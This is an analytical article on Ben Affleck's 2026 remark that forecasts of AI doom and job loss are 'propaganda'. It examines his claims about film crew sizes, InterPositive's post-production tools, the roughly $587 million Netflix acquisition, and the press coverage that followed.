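# Ben Affleck's claim that predictions of AI doom and job loss are propaganda

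## What Affleck said at Screentime and what he was talking about

Ben Affleck, the American actor and filmmaker, has become one of Hollywood's most prominent advocates of artificial intelligence. In an on-stage interview in Los Angeles on 30 September 2026, he called predictions that AI will kill everyone or wipe out half of white-collar jobs "propaganda". He also said that films now being made with AI employ at least as many people as before. His remarks got more attention than an actor's views on technology usually do, partly because Netflix had bought his AI company, InterPositive, in March for a reported $587 million.

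Affleck made his name with *Good Will Hunting*, the Academy Award-winning film that he wrote and starred in with Matt Damon. He went on to direct *The Town*, *Argo* and *Air*, and he and Damon founded the production company Artists Equity, according to MovieMaker. In 2022 he set up InterPositive with little publicity. It makes software for post-production, the work on a film after shooting, such as editing, visual effects and colour. Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) reports that the company had about a dozen staff. Affleck became a senior adviser to Netflix after it bought InterPositive, and in August TIME's *Ben Affleck* (2026) placed him among the magazine's 100 most influential people in AI.

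Screentime is Bloomberg's annual conference on the entertainment business. The fourth edition ran on 30 September and 1 October 2026 at Nya Studios in Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg Media's press release announcing the speakers, *Ben Affleck, Donna Langley, Tarek Mansour, Ted Sarandos, Mikey Shulman, Matt Belloni* (2026). Lucas Shaw, Bloomberg's managing editor for media and entertainment, hosted the event and interviewed Affleck. The effect of AI on creative work was one of five themes listed on Bloomberg's event page. The press release and event page both describe Affleck as chief executive of Artists Equity and as a director, actor, writer and producer. Neither mentions InterPositive or his post at Netflix, although Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, was also an announced speaker.

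Bloomberg's pages give only the dates of the conference, but *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition* (Cheng, 2026) puts Affleck's interview on the Wednesday night, 30 September. The trade site TheWrap published the article at 9:03 that evening, and most of the other coverage followed over the next two days. In January Damon had said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Netflix wanted films to restate their plots for distracted viewers, and Cheng led with Affleck's denial of this rather than his remarks on AI.

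### AI in *Animals*

Affleck's Netflix thriller *Animals* was due out nine days later. He directed and co-wrote the film, and plays a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles who has to raise a ransom after kidnappers take his son. The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck says he used AI 'for lots of things' in 'Animals'* (2026) gives the release date as 9 October, on Netflix and in select cinemas.

He told Shaw that he had used AI "for lots of things" in the film but would not say what they were. He said film-makers create an illusion of reality, and compared revealing the uses to a magician telling the audience before the show that "there's another bunny under here" and that one of the spectators is a plant.

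Affleck called *Animals* a good example because it is "a very human movie", with no scenes in space and no visual effects. He said AI let the film-makers work faster in some cases, "really mostly in post-production", and do things they could not otherwise have done. The trade paper Deadline printed the fullest version of these remarks, which Cele|bitchy's *Ben Affleck used AI ‘for lots of things’ in ‘Animals’* (2026) reproduces.

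Some outlets took the "good example" to be an example of ethics. The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026) prints the same quotation with "(of how to use AI ethically)" added, and GamesRadar+'s *Ben Affleck used AI for "lots of things"* follows that reading. In Deadline's version, Affleck goes straight on to the lack of visual effects, which suggests he was making the more modest point that AI is useful even on an ordinary drama. The added words have some basis, though, because he spoke of using AI "in an ethical way" elsewhere in the interview.

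That same week he gave The Hollywood Reporter a second reason for his silence, as reported in Film-News.co.uk's *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI* (2026). He described AI as one more post-production tool and said that spotting it spoils a film for the viewer, "just like a bad visual effect". A director can reasonably want viewers not to notice it, but his silence means that outsiders can't check what he says about AI and jobs against the film he knows best.

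### The remark about propaganda

Affleck used the word "propaganda" in a single spoken sentence about how people's view of AI changes. Preston Fore's *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs* (2026), an article in the business magazine Fortune, has the longest quotation. Affleck starts from the moment when AI stops being a "nebulous, abstract, terrifying alien". He then imitates someone frightened, saying "It's going to kill us all, we're paperclips" and that AI is "going to wipe out half of white-collar jobs", and ends the list with "all this propaganda". When people "actually see what it is", he continues, they find "another form of computing that does tools and is a technological advancement".

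The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up everything, including people, to make more of them. The jobs figure resembles a well-known forecast about half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Affleck left out "entry-level", so the forecast he dismissed is much larger than the well-known one.

Affleck may well have been describing the fears of his colleagues in the film business, though Fore takes him to mean people in general. Fore's quotation leaves this unclear, because it begins mid-thought, with a "once" that Fore supplied in brackets, and the "they" who come to see what AI is have no antecedent. But The A.V. Club quotes what seems to be the end of the same sentence, in which Affleck calls AI "in keeping with the longstanding series of technological improvements" in film and television. If he did mean his colleagues, he mentioned human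 extinction and office work in passing, as examples of the frightening talk that film-makers hear before they try the tools.

On either reading, Affleck claims that fear fades with use. That may be true, but it is not an argument against the two forecasts, because people also get used to dangerous things, as most drivers have with cars.

He was partly describing his own history. He said in the interview that he "kind of had a heart attack" when he first took in what AI could do (The News International, *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking*, 2026). He rang Damon and told him that they should make as many films as they could in the next few years "because we're finished". Then he started working on how to use the technology, and the alarm passed. But that fear was about Hollywood. Working with editing tools could plausibly teach a director whether AI is about to put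 directors out of work, but it is much less clear what it could teach him about accountants' jobs, or about how AI systems far more capable than those tools would behave.

Affleck did express some worries, all of which concern people relying too heavily on a tool that works. He told Shaw that he worries about his children's schooling, a 30% rise in the number of A grades at colleges over three years, "learned helplessness" and responsible use.

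### The remark about film crews

Affleck made the employment remark in a different part of the conversation, about Hollywood. Fore first reports him saying that he hasn't seen film-makers use AI simply to "smash costs or do heinous things". Affleck then says that AI is in use on films that have "the same number of people—in fact, more people technically are being employed". Fore then cautions that US film and video production lost 49,000 jobs between 2016 and 2026, by the Labor Department's count.

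Affleck is talking here about crew size, the number of people who work on one production. Employment in the whole industry also depends on how many productions there are. Suppose studios go from making ten films with 200 people on each to making eight with 210 on each. Every crew is larger, but the number of jobs falls from 2,000 to 1,680. Affleck's statement and the Labor Department's figure can therefore both be right.

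Affleck doesn't explain "technically" in any of the published quotations. He most likely means that someone has to run the AI tools, so a film that keeps its usual crew and adds a few specialists employs more people. But the total can rise even when some existing jobs disappear. Suppose a film employs 200 people, 30 of them in post-production. AI replaces six of the 30, and the producers hire eight people to operate it. The film now employs 202 people, which is technically more, but a fifth of the old post-production jobs are gone. Affleck says he mostly used AI in post-production, so counting the whole crew is an imprecise way to measure its effect on jobs.

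Affleck named no film and gave no figure in the quotations the press published. *Animals* would be the obvious case to examine, but that would require knowing what the AI did on it and who would otherwise have done that work, which he had already declined to discuss.

### Fortune's headline

The first reports, on 30 September and 1 October, were mostly about *Animals* and Netflix. Those in The A.V. Club and GamesRadar+ don't mention propaganda. The propaganda remark became the focus on 2 October, when Fortune ran Fore's article under a headline that combined both remarks. In the first half of the headline, Affleck calls predictions that AI will wipe out jobs, or kill us all, "just propaganda". The second half reads "In fact, more people technically are being employed".

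The colon in the headline presents the remark about crews as evidence against the forecasts. Affleck said "in fact" to correct himself, from "the same number of people" on these films to more people, but in the headline he seems to be correcting the forecasters. The headline also shortens "half of white-collar jobs" to "jobs". Someone who reads only the headline will think Affleck said AI is raising employment in general, which he doesn't say anywhere in the article. Fore's own text is more careful, because the two quotations are several paragraphs apart and a sentence about Hollywood introduces the one on employment.

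Fox News published its version the same morning, with a different slant. In *Ben Affleck rejects 'propaganda' opposing AI, insists emerging technology will help filmmakers*, Wulfsohn (2026) attributes the propaganda to opponents of AI. The article's summary places it "in Hollywood", though neither of Affleck's examples is about Hollywood.

### Four questions to keep apart

Pulled apart again, the two remarks contain three claims about the world, and no single body of evidence could settle them all.

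- Films made with AI employ as many people as before, or more. This is about the present, and production payrolls could in principle confirm or refute it.
- AI will not wipe out half of white-collar jobs. This is about the future. Employment figures can show whether a decline has started, but a forecast with years left to run can survive a quiet labour market. Film crews tell us little here, since so many of their members build sets, rig lights or drive trucks.
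- AI will not kill us all. No statistics exist for an event of this kind. The evidence has to come from how AI systems behave now, from what their builders expect to be able to build, and from whether the arguments for the danger hold up.

The word "propaganda" raises a fourth question, about motive. Propaganda is a message that people spread to serve their own ends rather than to inform. It can still be accurate. A wartime government that wants its citizens to eat less bread, for example, may print true figures about the wheat harvest on its posters. A forecaster with nothing to gain can also be wrong. In everyday speech the word often means, more loosely, "nonsense from people with an agenda", and Affleck probably meant it that way. Used like that, it accuses the forecasters both of having an agenda and of being wrong, and proving the first would not prove the second.

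In the sentence the press quoted from Screentime, Affleck didn't say whose propaganda it was. On Rogan's podcast in January, he had attributed the alarming talk to people who need to justify the valuations of AI companies, according to Fox News. If he still meant this in September, then Wulfsohn's headline is wrong about whom he was accusing, because he meant people selling AI, not people opposing it. Such a financial interest is a good reason to check a forecast more carefully, including Affleck's own reassurance, since he has just sold an AI company.

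## Affleck's case that AI is a tool for film-makers

By the time he spoke at Screentime, Affleck had been telling audiences for almost two years that AI is a tool and won't replace film-makers. He argues that AI works by imitation, so it can take over much of the slow, expensive labour of making a film but can't judge what is worth filming or when a scene works. This is a serious argument about films, and he has worked in the business for some 30 years, but it is weaker when he extends it to AI in general.

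### The argument from taste

Affleck made this case to investors on 13 November 2024, at CNBC's Delivering Alpha conference. According to CNBC's transcript, he appeared with Gerry Cardinale, the investor who co-founded Artists Equity with him and Damon. The interviewer, David Faber, asked how close a service like Netflix was to producing new James Bond films from nothing. HuffPost's *Ben Affleck's Thoughts On AI In The Movie Industry Go Viral* quotes Affleck's reply that this was "not possible now" and "highly unlikely" in future, and that films would be among the last things AI replaced, "if everything gets replaced".

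Affleck argued that language models only recombine what already exists. Berger (2024), in *Ben Affleck says AI can’t ‘replace human beings making films’*, quotes him calling AI a "craftsman at best" that can write Elizabethan-sounding verse but cannot "write you Shakespeare". Affleck said that art is "knowing when to stop", which takes taste. His example was a few actors in a room and someone with the taste to choose among the things they try.

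He said AI would lack this ability "for a meaningful period of time", which left open the possibility that it would gain it later. By October 2026 he had become firmer. The News International quotes him telling Bloomberg that he doesn't believe there will "ever" be a way to type in a request and get a movie "that people want to see". This is partly a prediction about audiences, because people might still prefer films made by other people even if software could produce a competent one on request.

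In 2024 Affleck acknowledged that AI threatened some film jobs. He said he wouldn't like to be in visual effects, because AI was going to "hammer that space", and that "maybe it shouldn't take 1,000 people to render something". He argued that more production could offset the lost work. If demand and spending stay the same, he said, studios should make more shows, perhaps two seasons of *House of the Dragon* in a year. He also said lower costs would help newcomers make the next *Good Will Hunting*. His argument depends on the prediction that studios will spend their savings on more productions, which has little to do with what AI can or can't do.

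The investors didn't know that Affleck had been running an AI company for two years. The company, InterPositive, stayed secret until Netflix bought it, according to The Next Web's *Netflix buys Ben Affleck's AI filmmaking startup* (2026). Moneywise reports that he applied for a patent on its technology that same month.

### "It goes to the mean"

On Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2026, Affleck, who had tried ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, said they write badly because AI "by its nature" goes "to the mean, to the average". He granted that they help with small plot problems, such as finding reasons for a letter to arrive two days late. The technology writer M.G. Siegler transcribed most of these remarks in *My Boy's Wicked Smart on AI*.

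The explanation is roughly right about how these systems start out. Developers first train them to predict the next word in large amounts of text, which favours predictable phrases over the original writing screenwriters are paid for. But developers then train them further on what people like and on whether answers are correct, so their output need not stay average. Siegler mostly agreed with Affleck about the prose, but thought Affleck was too dismissive of the interesting things chatbots do produce.

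Damon gave the best example of what they both think AI lacks. In *The Smashing Machine*, Dwayne Johnson's character is in hospital after an overdose and pulls the sheet over his head. Johnson had told Damon that the moment came from two memories: his father's struggles with drugs or drink, and his mother pulling a sheet over her head when doctors told her she had lung cancer. Affleck said in No Film School's *Ben Affleck and Matt Damon Tear Apart the Myth of AI* that no AI can do that. The story explains how Johnson found the scene, but it is harder to know whether an audience could tell it from a good imitation, since viewers see the gesture and not the memories behind it.

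Affleck told Rogan that AI will be a tool "just like visual effects". Actors could wear parkas and play a scene in a studio, and the film-makers could then make it look like the North Pole. He pointed out that Hollywood has been faking things for a long time, from the painted backdrops behind Spencer Tracy and Katharine Hepburn's car to the digitally multiplied crowds in *Invictus*. He thought existing law protected actors against the sale of their likeness and that the unions would manage the rest. But one of his examples of progress would eliminate jobs, because a superhero film would no longer need "500 guys in Singapore making $2 an hour" to render its graphics.

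He then moved on to AI in general and made three claims that bear directly on the forecasts he would later call propaganda.

- People adopt new technology slowly and incrementally, so nothing is about to "wipe everything out".
- Companies say there will soon be "no more work" because they have to justify their valuations and their spending on data centres.
- Progress is flattening. ChatGPT-5, he said, was about 25% better than ChatGPT-4 and cost about four times as much in electricity and data.

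The transcripts differ on the third point. In Siegler's version, Affleck gives his own judgement: "So that's plateauing". In the Fox News version, he attributes the claim to others: "So they say that's like plateauing". He does not say in either version who measured the 25% or what they measured. He was describing the models of 2025, and the claim has not held for later ones.

### From alarm to "Skynet"

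In October 2026 Affleck explained how he got over the fear that had once made him call Damon and say they were finished. His longest account was on GQ's podcast *One More Question*, which Europa Press' *Ben Affleck se revela como un entusiasta y experto en inteligencia artificial* (2026) summarises in Spanish. He had liked computers since he was young and had taught himself some Python, a programming language, though he criticises the results. His fame got him into Google and OpenAI, where he asked the engineers about their work. Realistic video made from a few keystrokes scared him at first, but he then concluded that the people building the technology had no experience of making films.

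Affleck was reassured partly by the chance to build something better. In a video that Netflix released in March, quoted in Moltenbrey's *A trusted companion or a wolf in sheep's clothing?*, he said he had worried that AI would "grow outside of the ecosystem of filmmakers and artists". His optimism is therefore more conditional than the word "propaganda" suggests. On this account, AI turns out well for film if people who care about film get to shape it.

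He was blunter about catastrophe, telling GQ that AI is not going "to turn on Skynet" and "that's not going to happen", as quoted in Cele|bitchy's *Ben Affleck: AI is not going ‘to turn on Skynet’* (2026). Skynet is the military computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Damon seems to have stayed worried. Three weeks before Screentime, TMZ's *Matt Damon Says A.I. is 'Big Thing to Worry About'* (2026) reported him saying that the possibility of AI wiping out humanity within the decade was worth losing sleep over.

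### How InterPositive's tools work

Affleck says that when people hear a film used AI, they imagine someone typing a description and getting a movie back. Text-to-video systems do work like that, at least for short clips. The model generates everything in the frame, including the people, the room, the light and the apparent lens, from patterns in its training videos. InterPositive's tools instead start with footage that a crew has already shot.

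The company began by making its own training material. Affleck told GQ that he filmed for about eight months with many cameras. According to Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, which includes a statement by Affleck, he filmed on a soundstage set up like a full production. He was uncomfortable that most models had learned from the work of people he knew, and he didn't think training models that way was a viable business.

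Footage is more useful for training if it comes with descriptions. Follows (2026), in *What does the patent behind Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI company*, explains a patent InterPositive received in December 2025 for a model that writes them. An ordinary vision model might label a clip "a man crosses the street". InterPositive's is meant to recognise the camerawork: the focal length of the lens, the movement and angle of the camera, and how much of the picture is in focus. The system trains it on individual frames from video clips, paired with labels of this kind. An editing model that learned from the labels could connect a cinematographer's vocabulary with how a picture looks, as Affleck says he wanted.

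Affleck's team then adapted existing models. He told GQ that his footage served as final-stage training for open models, which developers publish for others to download and modify. Another developer had already trained each model on the basics of images or video, and his team trained it further on narrow tasks, such as replacing a background or correcting the light. The company deliberately kept its models small and focused them on film-making technique "rather than performances".

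Affleck's own footage accounts only for the last stage of training, which matters for his claim to have built something ethical. Whether the underlying models had learned from his colleagues' films depends on which models he used and what their developers trained them on. He named no models in the passage that Europa Press quotes.

The last round of learning happens on each production. The director shoots the film as usual, and the model then learns from the dailies, the raw footage from each day's shoot. "You are building a model from your own material," Affleck says in the Netflix video. The film-makers can then use it to remove the wires from a stunt, reframe a shot, change the lighting, improve a background or "get a shot you missed", as he puts it in Michigan Public's *Netflix acquires Ben Affleck's AI company* (2026).

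Most of this description comes from Affleck and Netflix, who had good reason to make the tools sound modest while Hollywood's unions were preparing for contract talks. But the patents are consistent with it. Follows read one and found that it supported the claim that InterPositive wants to help people make films the way they do now. Moneywise also describes a system that learns from a production's own dailies.

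Affleck slightly overstates the contrast with text prompts. Tools that supply a missed shot or fill in the wall behind an erased wire also generate pictures that no camera recorded. They differ from text-to-video systems in how tightly the existing footage constrains the result.

### A missing shot, with and without the tool

Suppose a thriller has an argument in a kitchen, and in the next scene an intruder walks in through the back door. While cutting the film, the editor finds that nobody filmed the door standing open, and the crew left the house weeks ago.

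The traditional remedy is a reshoot. The producers rent the house again and send back, say, 15 people for a day. A set dresser puts the kitchen back as it was, electricians recreate the evening light, a camera crew films the door, and drivers and caterers transport and feed everyone. The editor cuts in the new shot, and a colourist matches it to the rest of the scene.

With InterPositive's tool, nobody goes back to the house. Several takes show the closed door behind the actors, and the model has learned the room, the lens and the light from the dailies. A visual effects artist uses it to generate a few versions of the door ajar. The director picks one, the artist fixes whatever looks wrong, and the colourist does the same job as before. Suppose this takes two people one day.

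Paid work has fallen from 15 days to two. The set dresser, the electricians, the camera crew, the drivers and the caterers have each lost a day, and someone in post-production has gained one. If all 15 worked on the original shoot, they are still on the crew list, so the film employs "the same number of people", as Affleck said at Screentime, but pays for fewer days of work.

That comparison is unfavourable to Affleck, because many productions would never have paid for the reshoot. On a small budget, the director would probably have cut around the gap and left the door unexplained. There the tool takes work from no one and the film makes more sense, which is the strongest version of Affleck's case. On a bigger film, a visual effects company might have built the shot by hand from the existing takes, so the tool would reduce that company's work. The Next Web expects the tools to speed up relighting,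 compositing (combining separate images into one shot) and continuity work, all of which people are currently paid to do.

A 2024 patent application suggests Affleck expected large savings. According to The A.V. Club's *We all know what AI mogul Ben Affleck means when he talks*, he offered a 50% cut in a production's visual effects budget and similarly large savings on set dressing and background actors. Visual effects budgets go largely on skilled labour, so it would be hard to halve one without paying for less of that labour.

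### What he does worry about

The fears Affleck listed at Screentime are about dependence. Psychologists use the term "learned helplessness" for giving up after finding that effort makes no difference. Affleck seems to use it more loosely, to mean that people will lose abilities they stop practising. The only figure he gave, as Fore quotes him, was the 30% rise in college A grades.

He named no source in that quotation, but the figure almost certainly comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026), a working paper from the University of California, Berkeley. Chirikov studied about 507,000 grades from 319 courses at one large, selective public university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. He scored each course from 0 to 1 by the share of its required tasks that were writing or coding, based on syllabuses published three months before ChatGPT's release. He then compared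 how grades changed after the release in courses with high and low scores.

Affleck presented an estimate for one kind of course at one university as a fact about colleges. The estimated 13-point rise in the share of A grades is about 30% of the 2022 average of 44%, but it is the difference between a course made up entirely of writing and coding and a course with none. On that scale from 0 to 1, the average course scored only 0.24, which implies an effect of about 3 points. This is consistent with the raw averages across all 319 courses, where the share of As rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025, an increase of about 9%.

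Others also described the paper loosely. Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026) reported that top grades had risen by 30% in classes where AI is useful. This is closer to the paper but still doesn't explain how the scale works. Chirikov told Axios that "we have a C student who is now an A student", but his paper points to a milder change, in which AI mainly turns A-minus and B-plus grades into As and has little effect on lower grades.

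The worry still has some basis. The rise in As was concentrated in courses where homework counted for a lot, and was close to zero in the others. If AI were helping students to learn, their exam results should have improved too, so Chirikov concludes that it was probably doing their homework. But *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan study of 138,386 students, found no robust effect on grades. It ruled out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale, which is less than half the step from a B-minus to a B. Most of its estimates are statistically indistinguishable from Chirikov's, so the researchers disagree mainly about whether effects of this size matter.

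Grades are a poor measure of helplessness, but Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also review several small experiments that come closer to what Affleck has in mind. Students who could use AI during graded work tended to do better while they had it and worse once the researchers took it away, sometimes worse than students who had never had it. AI tutors designed to guide students through a problem instead improved their later unaided work.

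His fear that AI will undermine degrees is hard to reconcile with his claim that talk of it taking office jobs is propaganda, unless he thinks employers will be much slower than students to use it. If AI can write the essays and code that earn good grades at a selective university, it can also do a fair amount of the office work employers give new graduates.

Affleck also wants rules for his own industry. He and hundreds of other Hollywood figures have signed on to the Creators Coalition on AI, a group founded in late 2025. According to TIME, it wants guardrails and shared standards that protect creative labour and prevent misuse. The group says its position is "not a full rejection of AI", and Michigan Public quotes its commitment to "responsible, human-centered innovation". That matches what Affleck told Rogan about likenesses and the unions. He thinks AI in film needs managing and that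 people in the business can do it.

### What editing tools can show about AI in general

Much of Affleck's confidence comes from tools that his own team designed to be narrow. They work on existing footage and do one task at a time, and the company says it built in restraints to keep creative decisions with the artists. If the tools work as he describes, they show that AI can be useful within such limits, but not how it behaves without them. People who warn of extinction are worried about far more capable systems, including AI agents, which use software and other tools on their own to pursue a goal over many steps.

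Affleck's general claims to Rogan are the parts of his case that bear on the forecasts, and they don't depend on InterPositive. The claim with the most historical support is that adoption will be slow. Offices took decades to reorganise around earlier technologies, and they may well take longer to adapt to AI than its developers expect. This is evidence against forecasts of mass job losses within a few years, but much weaker evidence about how many jobs will eventually be lost.

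Affleck's 2024 argument about taste doesn't support his claim about job-loss predictions either. If films will be among the last things AI replaces, most other things would go first. Someone could accept his argument and still expect AI to take half of white-collar jobs, because a lot of office work doesn't require taste. A screenplay that "goes to the mean" is a bad screenplay, but an accountant does the job properly by filling in a tax return exactly as any other competent accountant would.

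## The Netflix sale and the response to his remarks

The writers who criticised Affleck in October focused mostly on the fact that he had sold an AI company to Netflix and was now promoting a Netflix film made with AI. They said little about taste or how quickly offices adopt new technology. How much his ties to Netflix should count against him depends partly on the terms of the sale, which are less certain than the often-repeated figure of $587 million suggests.

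### Where the $587 million figure comes from

Affleck quietly founded InterPositive in 2022 and served as its chief executive, according to the Deadline report reprinted in Celebitchy's *Ben Affleck used AI ‘for lots of things’ in ‘Animals’* (2026). Netflix announced on 5 March 2026 that it had bought the company, but did not give a price. FilmTake's *Netflix’s $600 Million AI Bet on the Future of Film Production* reports that Netflix confirmed only that a team of 16 engineers and researchers would join it and that Affleck would become a senior adviser. The article adds that Netflix rarely buys companies and has usually preferred to build its own technology.

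Six days later, Bloomberg Law's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) cited anonymous sources who said that Netflix had paid somewhat less than $600 million in cash, and that InterPositive's owners would earn more if the company met certain performance targets. At that price, the deal was one of Netflix's biggest purchases ever. TheWrap's *Netflix to Pay Up to $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI Company* reported that Netflix declined to comment, and listed Affleck among the investors who would earn more if the targets were met.

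The more precise figure comes from Netflix's accounts, and most of the press noticed it in July. *Ben Affleck's big payday* (Gray, 2026), a Daily Mail story, credits The Hollywood Reporter with finding it in the Form 10-Q, a quarterly financial report, that Netflix filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 17 July. A day later, the subheading of The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck's AI venture lands $587m Netflix payday after surprise acquisition* (2026) called it the "exact purchase price".

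The figure was approximate, and Netflix had already published it in the spring, in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for January to March. A note there records that Netflix completed an acquisition in March for "approximately $587 million, consisting of cash consideration", but does not name the company.

Even so, the company is almost certainly InterPositive. Netflix (2026) told shareholders in April that it had acquired InterPositive in the first quarter, and Bloomberg's sources said it paid in cash. The cash flow statement in the quarterly report shows that Netflix spent $585.7 million on acquisitions in total that quarter. The unnamed company's price accounts for all of that, so if it were another business, there would be no cash spending left for InterPositive. The two figures differ by about $1 million, which is unremarkable because buyers commonly subtract the acquired company's own cash from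 the amount they report spending.

The price works out to nearly $37 million for each of the 16 people who moved, so Netflix was clearly paying for what it expected the technology to do. It could afford the price, as the same note lists a $2.8 billion termination fee from its failed bid for most of Warner Bros. Discovery. That bid ended a week before the InterPositive announcement.

The size of the performance payments is unclear. If $600 million was the maximum total and Netflix paid $587 million at the start, only about $13 million depended on the targets, which seems a small incentive for a deal of this size. Bloomberg's sources may have rounded, or the payments could be larger and come on top of the price. US accounting rules require a buyer to treat such payments as wages, outside the purchase price, when the sellers lose them by leaving their jobs. Netflix's note on the acquisition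 does not mention any further payments, so the final cost could be higher than either published figure.

### Affleck's objection, and his share

In October, Affleck disputed the price on GQ's podcast. According to Europa Press's paraphrase, he told the journalist Zach Baron in passing that the deal was not for the figure people had given and that he was not the only owner. He gave no figure of his own.

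Affleck and Netflix could both be right. He may have been thinking of the $600 million in the March headlines, which was more than Netflix paid in cash, or objecting to the idea that the whole sum went to him. If he meant that Netflix did not pay about $587 million for InterPositive, then Netflix's accounts are the better evidence, even though quarterly accounts are unaudited. A listed company that misstates an acquisition risks trouble with regulators and lawsuits from shareholders, while Affleck would risk very little by playing down the sale on a podcast.

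His point about ownership fairly corrects some of the coverage. *Ben Affleck anunță un nou proiect* (Jucan, 2026), an article on the Romanian news site HotNews, has a headline announcing that Affleck had collected more than half a billion dollars from Netflix. But Europa Press reports that he sought outside financing for InterPositive, and founders who raise money from investors normally give up part of the company. He also told GQ that he had used a second company to create the training footage. It is unclear who owned that company and whether Netflix bought it too.

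Affleck's stake in the company is unknown, as are the other owners, the performance targets and his pay as an adviser. A 10% stake would have brought him about $59 million before tax, and a 60% stake about $352 million. In the Fortune article, Fore cites an estimate of $300 million for Affleck's entire fortune, but that figure doesn't show how much of the company he owned, and it comes from a website that guesses at celebrities' wealth.

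Affleck may still have a financial reason to reassure people about AI. If TheWrap is right that the performance targets apply to him, he earns more when InterPositive does well, and it will probably do better if film crews don't see its tools as a threat. That matters more for judging his remarks than the size of his share, because money he has already received gives him no further reason to reassure anyone. He also has an interest as a producer, since Artists Equity, the film company he runs with Damon, gains directly if films become cheaper to make.

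### How the press used the sale

Fortune gives the sale price in the caption under the main photograph, in the same sentence as Affleck's view that fears of extinction are overblown, and Fore repeats it right after the propaganda quotation. Fore never accuses Affleck of bias, but the industry job figures later in the article make readers more likely to suspect it. Fore also mentions another filmmaker involved in AI, James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator* and joined the board of the AI company Stability AI in 2024.

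Jarrod Jones of The A.V. Club was much blunter. He wrote that "of course" Affleck would extol his own "ethical" use of AI, given that Netflix had bought his start-up, and "of course" he would use InterPositive's technology in his latest film for Netflix. The claim about the film is a reasonable guess. Deadline also wrote that Affleck was showing off the company's technology in *Animals*, but in the Screentime remarks that the two outlets quote, he says only that he used AI.

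Jones makes a better point almost in passing when he describes InterPositive's tools as doing post-production work that a well-trained employee might otherwise do "for things like money and benefits". This objection is about the tools' effect on other people's wages, so it would be just as strong if Affleck had given the company away.

At Fox News, Wulfsohn presented Affleck as responding to AI's opponents. According to the article's summary, Affleck says AI is "additive to the film industry and not a threat to directors or jobs", which goes further than his remark about crew sizes on some current films. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions the sale, so anyone who read only those would think he was speaking just as a director and would not learn that he had sold an AI company.

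Celebitchy objected more to Affleck's secrecy about his use of AI than to the money. Its writer, Kaiser, accused him of "playing fast and loose with where exactly he used AI". Kaiser recalled the debate over whether *The Brutalist*'s use of AI should hurt its chances at the Oscars, and lamented that less than two years later a director could be this casual about using it. The GamesRadar+ headline also mentioned Affleck's reluctance to give details.

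The complaint was fair that week, but Affleck soon became more forthcoming. On 9 October, the day *Animals* came out, TheWrap published Chitwood's (2026) interview with him, *Ben Affleck on ‘Radically’ Reworking ‘Animals’*. Its subheading lists "what he used AI for in his kidnapping thriller" as a topic.

Neither Jones nor Kaiser addressed the propaganda claim. They understandably focused on the film, since they were writing for people who follow films. Their objections do not bear on the forecasts of AI doom and job loss, and a labour economist or an AI researcher would be better placed to judge whether those forecasts are propaganda.

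### The complaints from March

Affleck had already drawn criticism in the spring, when people learned that InterPositive existed. The Ankler, a Hollywood trade newsletter, contrasted the sale with the open letters and full-page advertisements about AI from the previous few weeks. It saw a paradox in stars warning the public that AI could steal their jobs while one of them was building an AI company.

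Winston (2026) reported on 27 March, in *Backlash against Ben Affleck for sale of his AI company to Netflix*, that the news surprised many people. According to the article's summary, Affleck had kept his ownership quiet "while speaking out against AI".

That description is unfair. Affleck had told both investors and Rogan's listeners that AI was a poor writer but a useful production tool, and his company is roughly what someone would found to make money from that belief. The better complaint is that he let both audiences think he was a disinterested observer. The sale was only a couple of months away when he spoke to Rogan.

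When Fortune wrote about Affleck in November 2024, it could not warn readers about his financial interest in AI, because InterPositive was still a secret. The same article noted that another AI enthusiast had "some skin in the game", because his venture firm had raised $243 million to back AI start-ups. The writer was plainly sceptical of Affleck, saying that he "too indulges in some AI advertisement" and describing his hopes for new film-makers as perhaps a little optimistic.

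Siegler didn't know about the company either when he praised Affleck's remarks to Rogan as good and coherent. Damon had called the subject "an area of expertise" for his friend on the podcast, but most listeners couldn't have known how true that was. Siegler's reaction is useful because it shows how someone with no reason to suspect Affleck's motives judged the argument. He mostly accepted the part about AI's bland prose, which anyone can check without trusting Affleck by asking a chatbot to write a scene.

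### Does his interest discredit him?

A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it. Affleck's claim should therefore be judged on the evidence, whatever he gained from the Netflix sale. He should judge the claims of the AI companies whose valuations he brought up on Rogan's podcast the same way.

Affleck's argument about AI's prose is easy to check, and so is his account of how InterPositive's tools work, which the company's patents broadly support. But he cited no film or figure to support his remark about film crews. Anyone who believes it is taking his word for it, so his reasons for saying it matter a good deal.

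His financial interest also bears most directly on this claim. InterPositive needs directors and crews to accept its tools, so he has an obvious commercial reason to say that the tools don't cost jobs. He has far less to gain from reassuring people in other fields, such as accountants. Demand for software that relights film scenes hardly depends on whether some future AI might kill everyone. Public alarm could make audiences and politicians hostile to anything that uses AI, which would hurt InterPositive too, but that motive is indirect. A bigger problem with his view of the forecasts is that his experience is in film-making, and this would be a problem even if he had never sold anything.

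Netflix has its own reasons to like what Affleck said about crews. It hopes to save money with AI, and an Academy Award winner is telling Hollywood that nobody is using the technology to "smash costs". In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast and at half the cost, when it expected to spend $20 billion on content. Sarandos told investors that results from InterPositive were still at an early stage, but Fortune wrote that the savings might become more important.

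None of this means that Netflix told him what to say. He did defend the company on another subject that same evening, when he walked back Damon's claim about repeated plots. According to Cheng, he clarified that Netflix gave him no notes on *Animals*. He had a reason to say this as an adviser to Netflix, but as the film's director he would also know whether it was true.

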